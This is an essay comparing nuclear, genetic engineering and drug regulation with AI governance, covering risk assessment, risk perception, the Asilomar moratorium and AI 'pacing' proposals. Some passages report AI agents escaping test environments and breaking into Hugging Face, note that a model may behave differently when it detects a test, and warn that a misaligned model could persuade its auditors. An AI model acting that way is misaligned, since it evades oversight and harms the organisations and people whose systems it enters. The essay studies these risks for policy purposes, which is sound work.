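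Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who thinks of a shared strainer can add it to the fault tree, but most regulators did not take clogged strainers seriously until the 1992 Barsebäck incident. The method can therefore give a precise and very reassuring number that is wrong because the fault tree left something out.

### As unlikely as a meteor

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody. In the worst accident it considered, 3,300 people would die soon afterwards. Brookhaven had earlier arrived at a figure of 3,400, but Rasmussen's team also estimated the probability of such an accident, at about one in a billion per reactor per year.

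The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same frequency it estimated for a meteor killing that many in an American town or city. Fires, air crashes and earthquakes were all far more likely to kill on that scale.

The comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary described a worse-than-average meltdown, with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand in total. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident would be about 1 in 10,000 each year, a hundred times that of the meteor. The summary correctly noted that doctors would struggle to notice these cancers among the 17,000 that the same population would normally get each year, but that would not make them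 less serious for the patients.

Rasmussen's team left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful and, in its press release, called the risk very low compared with other natural and man-made dangers.

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included a member of the utilities' research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised reactor safety.

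In September 1978, Lewis's group reported that event trees and fault trees were the best tools available. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the margins of error, including the factor of five in either direction for the probabilities, were much too narrow. The data were often thin, and nobody knew how to quantify common-cause failures. The group also found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that the executive summary of Rasmussen's report described the full report poorly.

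The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement in January 1979. It withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The utilities' research institute disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

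Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the study's figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. One accident cannot prove the figure wrong, but it makes the industry's confidence look misplaced.

Yet the detailed analysis had been useful. More than three years before Three Mile Island, it had identified small leaks and operator errors as bigger dangers than large pipe breaks. Lewis wanted the NRC to rely on the method more. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he said regulators should use it to find a plant's real weaknesses. Risk assessment has proved much better for finding such weaknesses than for informing the public about how safe a technology is overall.

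### Ranking thirty risks

While Lewis's group was at work, the Oregon psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein were studying how other people judged the same dangers. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), they had the risks of 30 activities and technologies compared by four groups: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, 25 members of the Active Club (a business and professional society) and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person gave the item they considered safest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky.

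The groups ranked these activities as follows, with 1 as the most dangerous:

| Activity | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the other groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. The League members and students both rated nuclear power the most dangerous activity, even though they gave it the lowest figure when asked to estimate deaths in an ordinary year. Not knowing how many people each activity killed might explain laypeople's lower correlations, but it does not explain their views on nuclear power.

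The respondents were thinking about disasters. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The researchers also had people rate each activity on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, familiar and controllable its risks were. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. A statistical analysis reduced the nine scales to two factors, roughly how much people dreaded a hazard and how unfamiliar it was. The experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

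The experts were a small and mixed group, including a lawyer and a geographer, so their ranking is weak evidence of what reactor specialists thought. They also had no record of nuclear disasters to consult. The researchers contrasted the public's disaster estimates with Rasmussen's worst-case figure of 3,300 deaths, although that figure left out later cancers and the NRC had just withdrawn its support for his estimate of the overall risk.

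### Four explanations for the gap

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks laypeople are often simply wrong about risk. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argued that a vivid disaster makes people neglect how unlikely it is, and that news coverage makes rare events seem common. He wanted expert agencies, partly shielded from public alarm, to weigh costs and benefits. Germany's decision to close reactors while it still burned coal fits his account, because few people dread a coal plant the way they dread a meltdown.

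Paul Slovic, one of the three Oregon psychologists, came to believe that the public was often weighing things that death counts omit. In his favourite example, deaths per ton of coal fell in American mines between 1950 and 1970, but deaths per miner rose slightly. A mine owner and a miner's family could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the work had become safer. Death counts also don't show that officials had imposed the risk on the winegrowers at Wyhl, which was part of what angered them.

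Sunstein replied that these apparent values may actually be factual mistakes. Someone who calls nuclear power uncontrollable may simply overestimate how often accidents happen. The Oregon surveys cannot rule this out, because the same people rated the risks and the reasons at about the same time.

Chernobyl shows how hard it can be to say who was mistaken about a risk. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* collects estimates of its eventual death toll ranging from 200 to 985,000. The lowest includes only deaths directly traceable to radiation, while the highest includes every death among the clean-up crews. Two estimates in between are 4,000 deaths among people in the most contaminated areas and 27,000 among everyone who received some extra radiation. In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-science" for questions like this, which look scientific but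 cannot be answered by science. Given the middle estimates, people who expected 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year were not being absurd, though those who expected 100,000 were probably wrong.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a third explanation, that people adopt the beliefs about risk that suit their cultural group. People who distrust big business tend to see industry as dangerous, while those who prize individual enterprise tend to dismiss its dangers. This might be why the businesspeople of the Active Club were less worried about nuclear power than the students. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans in which the people who knew most about science and numbers were the most divided over climate change. If the same is true of other risks, explaining the facts better may not reduce disagreement.

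The British sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which laypeople knew things the experts did not. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government banned the sale of sheep there. Officials said the ban would last three weeks because they expected the soil to lock in the caesium. Clay does this, but grass kept absorbing caesium from the hills' acidic peat, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

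Officials also advised farmers to graze their sheep in the cleaner valleys, which would have used up the grass they needed for winter. When scientists penned some sheep on the hills for an experiment, farmers warned that animals used to roaming would sicken behind fences. The sheep did sicken, and the scientists abandoned the trial. The farmers had no special knowledge of caesium chemistry, but they could have corrected several mistakes if asked.

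These explanations are compatible, and each fits some of the evidence. But Sunstein's remedy of leaving more to experts works only when they have good data and broadly agree. On the gravest risks from AI, experts lack good data and do not broadly agree.

### What the public and AI specialists expect

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited. In a Pew study published in 2025, 56% of about 1,000 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who leads this research at Pew, about this gap, which the programme's summary calls "night and day".

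Many of the public's fears about AI differ from its fears about nuclear power, though both cases may appear to involve calm experts and a frightened public. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% said they feared losing jobs to AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. These are gradual harms that people can imagine in their own lives. Some specialists pay more attention than the public does to the prospect of a sudden catastrophe.

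In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The result is alarming, but it does not mean that the experts expect mass death. Catastrophes included financial losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold Fukushima would easily have met, as well as the deaths of more than a million people.

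The public and the industry also disagree about how quickly AI will advance. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff. Among the public, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but 5% of American workers said the same about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The groups seem to reason similarly about the economy but start from different beliefs about the technology.

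Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, but they have money and careers at stake. Outside experts are more cautious about timelines. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

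Past forecasts suggest that outsiders should expect AI advances sooner than they do. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters predicted long-term dangers, and *Assessing near term accuracy* checked 38 of their shorter-range forecasts against what had happened by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the specialists had given AI less than a 10% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved it that July. But both groups forecast much better than educated members of the public. This partly supports Sunstein, since expertise did help, though anyone who had relied on the experts would still have been unprepared for the speed of AI progress.

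So far, AI has not divided Americans along party lines in the way Kahan might predict. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to play a role in regulating it, and most adults in both parties worry that AI is moving too fast. That could change if one party adopts AI as its cause, as happened with climate change.

### No agreed way to calculate an AI disaster

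Rasmussen and his critics argued about probabilities, but they agreed on what a meltdown was and roughly what had to fail to cause one. AI specialists disagree even about what kind of disaster to expect. Some fear a model that deliberately escapes human control, others a terrorist using AI to design a virus, and others a gradual loss of human power without any single accident.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The audience at the public event, a discussion at Harvard, gave a median of about 50%, but people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried. *The AI Risk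 Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures whose estimates run from 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of them gave no date, and they did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

More discussion does not seem to resolve the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, while superforecasters' was 0.38%, even though members of both groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

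Nobody has a fault tree for AI that would show how the 18 risks rated above 10% are connected, and the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends on those connections. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all had a single common cause, such as one reckless company, it would be only 10%.

Even with better data, analysts may not be able to build a risk tree for advanced AI. A pump fails at about the same rate whether or not an engineer is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Its developer may also replace it within months, and old failure records may not apply to the new model. Analysts can still draw useful trees for narrow cases, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, and the incidents of 2026 provide some data. But a licensing law that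 required developers to prove that the total risk was below one in a million would encourage the same false precision as the summary of Rasmussen's study.

### When AI does the persuading

Unlike a reactor, a chatbot can argue with the people who judge its risks. Nuclear utilities could hire publicists, but a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with every voter, and do it better than skilled people.

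*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, after subtracting what people would have given anyway.

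The AI persuaded people better than the debaters did largely because it said more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

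When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid to read the messages, whereas most voters would not read them. None of the experiments tested whether AI can persuade people that AI is safe, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

A company could use a model to defend its safety record or, more subtly, choose which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a model with harmful aims could sway the people who audit it. An auditor who asks a model to explain its suspicious behaviour would be having the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive.

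Regulators could limit the length of submissions, have someone check each claim and leave time between a hearing and a decision, because AI loses its advantage when it has to work at human speed. Slow cross-examination worked well at the Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on emergency cooling. Elections offer less protection, since a campaign can save its most persuasive messages for the final week.

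### Judging the overseers

Few citizens could have checked Rasmussen's fault trees, and Udall, a lawyer by training, was not a reactor expert either. But he could tell that something was wrong with how the NRC had presented the study, and his letters led to a review by people who could check it. This suggests that citizens may not need to understand a machine if they can judge whether the people overseeing it are independent and do their work properly. Similarly, The New Atlantis article argues that the real question about today's reactors is whether the organisations behind them can be safe.

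In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson could judge experts by their credentials, their past record, their financial interests, how well they answer objections and whether other experts agree with them. He warned that agreement means little if the experts all got their opinion from the same source. If ten experts rely on one company's test results, for example, an error in those results could mislead all of them.

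Most of these checks are possible for AI. Anyone can ask who chooses and pays an auditor, whether it can publish without permission and whether it has ever stopped a release. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, and voters can see that conflict of interest without technical knowledge. In the survey LeoDex describes, 15% of the Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 43% trusted independent experts.

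But an independent overseer can still miss a serious danger, as the NRC's inspectors did at Davis-Besse. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their models, so an outsider may have little to examine. Many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them by working for those companies, so a strict rule against past industry ties would exclude some of the most capable inspectors.

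The public also cannot decide which expert to believe from their independence alone. If two equally honest assessors put the chance of disaster at 1% and 50%, a voter has no simple way to choose between them. The voter can insist that both publish their reasoning, but must then decide how much risk to accept while the experts still disagree. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced much the same problem in 1976, when their city asked a panel of laypeople whether genetic engineering experiments should go ahead at Harvard.

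## Genetic engineering and the scientists' moratorium

The laboratory that divided Cambridge was meant for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different species. Biologists, many of them in California, learned to do this in the early 1970s, using enzymes to cut the DNA. They could, for example, attach a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the frog gene every time it divided.

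The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He dropped the idea after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked him in 1971 what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. But by 1974 some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment, which, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, "really shocked" Berg.

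### Eleven biologists ask for a pause

On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

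They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also proposed that scientists from around the world meet early the next year to review the evidence.

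The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. Szilárd had much less success when he asked nuclear physicists merely to keep their results secret.

### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Many of the scientists wanted to resume their experiments at once. The lawyers warned them that they could face ruinous lawsuits if an experiment made somebody ill, and on the last day nearly everyone voted to resume under restrictions.

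They agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels, each of which added to the precautions of the one before:

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
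| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Changes that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers, treated waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists relied most on weakened bacteria. They planned to create strains that could not survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would be harmless even if somebody broke the other rules. This was harder than they expected, and the NIH did not approve the first such strain until the end of 1976.

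Some experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs and with genes for toxins. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning, and they expected all these rules to change as researchers learned more about the risks.

The NIH released its own guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding.

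### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the riskiest experiments in 1974, and the heads of several had signed the letter. Many others depended on a plasmid from Stanley Cohen, another signatory, who made researchers promise in writing not to use it for certain dangerous experiments. The NIH also paid for much of the American work, so anyone who defied the moratorium risked losing future grants. Academic biologists had little reason to cheat in secret, because they earn credit by publishing, and a published paper would have exposed them. The wait was also short, since most of the work could resume after seven months.

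The field had not yet attracted much money, but it soon would. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on a technique that Cohen had developed with Herbert Boyer, who had also signed the letter. The resulting patents eventually earned about $255 million. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA.

Researchers became less careful once they were racing for something valuable. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was trying to copy the rat insulin gene. In early 1977 the team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the copies and started again with an approved plasmid, but the public did not learn of the breach for months.

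### The Cambridge residents' panel

Harvard wanted to build its P3 laboratory in an old biology building with a long-standing ant problem. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

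After a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also decided to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because he expected each side to spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists, because biologists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any without a fixed opinion. He instead picked Cambridge residents, including a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became the chairman. None of the members worked on recombinant DNA, but they were not a random sample of the city. One was a doctor who specialised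 in infectious diseases, and another, Sheldon Krimsky, had studied physics and philosophy.

Sullivan asked the residents whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. They could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. Over several months they spent about a hundred hours visiting laboratories and interviewing scientists on both sides. At one session they sat like a jury while supporters and opponents of the research argued their cases and questioned each other. This let the residents judge the experts by how well they answered objections, which is one of Goldman's tests.

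The Harvard Crimson reported that in January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Every P3 experiment would have to use bacteria weakened so that no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Researchers would have to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and check whether any were living in laboratory workers' guts. The board also wanted a community member on each university's safety committee and a separate city committee to oversee the work.

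The council put most of this into law in February. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls it the country's first law regulating recombinant DNA research. The law covered every laboratory in Cambridge, regardless of who funded the work, and banned P4 experiments.

Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the dispute, both told the Crimson that the panel had impressed them. Wald's praise counts for more because the panel had decided to allow research that he opposed. The city adapted the law for commercial laboratories in 1981, and with the law in place Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

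The panel is good evidence that laypeople can make a sensible decision about a technical risk when they have months to learn and access to people who disagree, whereas surveys of risk perception record something closer to a first impression. But the Cambridge residents started with guidelines that experts had written and had to decide only whether those were strict enough, not work out the chance of an epidemic. Later research suggested that the danger was very small, so their extra conditions probably prevented no illness. Nobody knew that in 1977, though, and the conditions were a small burden compared with an outbreak.

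### Companies outside the guidelines

Cambridge's law filled a gap in the federal rules. The NIH guidelines applied to institutions that received federal research money, but a company that paid for its own experiments could legally ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to industry. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, partly because a law would be harder to revise than guidelines, and none passed.

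By then the research looked less dangerous. Specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not settle in a healthy human gut, and that a bit of foreign DNA would not make it cause epidemics. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, December 1977) reported an overflow crowd at an NIH meeting about relaxing the guidelines. The NIH loosened them substantially from 1979 and within a few years exempted most experiments.

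Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily because they feared lawsuits and a stricter law, and because complying became easier as the NIH relaxed the rules. The guidelines generally limited cultures to 10 litres, far too little for commercial production, but the NIH granted exceptions. In 1982 Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made in bacteria with Genentech's methods.

The rules became looser just as the work became profitable, which looks suspicious. But the evidence had also changed, and Berg and colleagues had said from the start that the rules should follow the evidence. Companies rarely had to choose between a large profit and a serious danger, so their good record is weak evidence of how they would choose.

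One company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, began testing outdoors before it had permission. In 1985 it injected trees on its roof in Oakland with a modified bacterium meant to protect crops from frost, and the Environmental Protection Agency later fined it. In 1986, ten years after the NIH guidelines, the federal government set out how existing agencies would regulate the industry's products.

### What the scientists left out

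The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had imposed and lifted the pause on their own, making public policy in private. Critics also objected that by discussing only how to do the research safely, the scientists had assumed it should go ahead.

Because the question was narrow, people who disagreed about much else could agree on safety measures such as gloves and air locks in a few days. They might have argued for years about the ethics of changing human genes. But the omissions mattered, because around the time of the meeting the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme, and rules to stop accidental escapes from laboratories could not have prevented that.

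### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The closest AI equivalent to Berg's letter came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that none could be confident its rivals would do the same.

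Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies would have had little use for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. This is partly right, but under the letter's proposal, companies would have spent the pause writing shared safety rules, which they could have done.

By the summer of 2026, many of the calls for restraint came from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if it became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the company had paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the industry might have to slow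 down so that society could prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

On September 12 Amodei proposed a plan he called "pacing". Companies would first admit embedded assessors to check that they kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. He was worried because AI was speeding up AI research, and because a more capable version of the agent swarm in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal the same day.

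Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Amodei instead proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

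Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. Berg had given up his own experiment before he asked anyone else to stop, whereas Anthropic promised to take only one step in the September plan alone, which was to admit assessors.

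### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the United States. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs cite the July statement as evidence that the companies began coordinating months earlier.

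The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, since praising a rival's essay is not a promise to follow it. But Amodei had seen the legal danger and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that they could start work without one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

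Felstead explains why a real agreement would be legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including many agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A joint pause could look like an agreement of this kind. Courts might not accept safety as a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who said competitive bidding would endanger the public.

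Felstead also considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test would trigger a pause. The developer would stop work on the failed model, and other companies would stop developing similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the scheme would carry little legal risk, but rivals might keep going. A contract with inspections and penalties would be more reliable, but those terms would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

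A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. An article in Lawfare proposes that federal agencies issue guidance saying they would weigh the benefits of genuine safety research before condemning it.

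Guidance would help with joint research, but a law would be better for a pause. If Congress required developers to stop at certain levels of capability, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. A law would also address the stronger part of the plaintiffs' complaint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that "private self-serving agreements" should not control AI safety. Kennedy said something similar about Asilomar.

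### Which conditions are missing

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the approach used to govern genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very risky. Shared norms mattered in 1974, but other conditions helped a lot. The NIH could cut off a biologist's funding, whereas the investors who fund frontier AI mostly want it to advance quickly. Universities were not selling recombinant DNA, so nobody could accuse them of fixing the market by agreeing to pause. AI companies would lose revenue by slowing down, and a rival that broke the agreement could take it.

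Cheating would also be easier to hide. A biologist had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it, but an AI company can profit from a training method it never reveals. Embedded assessors could catch some violations if every serious competitor let the assessors in. Chinese companies would have to do so too, which is why Amodei's plan eventually depends on governments. The number of organisations is less of a problem, because only a few companies can currently build the most capable models.

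Berg and his colleagues needed only two sentences to describe the experiments they wanted to halt. It is harder to halt only the dangerous part of AI development, because an ordinary training run may improve both a model's medical advice and its hacking. The closest equivalent to their moratorium is probably a limit on AI that designs its own successors, like the narrower ban that Representative Casar wants.

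Biologists also had a believable way to resume safely, because they could breed bacteria that died outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable way to contain their systems. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

The case for slowing down is nevertheless stronger in one way than it was in 1974. Berg's group knew of no recombinant organism that had harmed anyone, and within three years the evidence was mostly reassuring. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and the incidents have become more serious since the 2023 letter.

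## Approval before sale: medicines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most governments forbid companies to sell a medicine or an airliner until a regulator has approved it. These companies lose money every week that a new product waits, whereas the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had almost nothing to sell. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. Both agencies deal with large private firms that know more about their products than any official does, and an AI regulator would also have to deal with such firms.

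### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required a safety test. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had labelled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

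Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The act required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell a sedative called thalidomide, which Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers who handled every new drug in the country, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Near the end of the 60-day review period, she asked Merrell for better evidence. She had no particular reason yet to think that thalidomide was dangerous,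 but the burden of proof was on Merrell, so she could refuse the application because the company had not shown that the drug was safe.

Merrell complained and sent more material, but Kelsey kept finding it inadequate. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time, and she asked whether the drug could also harm a fetus. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The FDA estimates that it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

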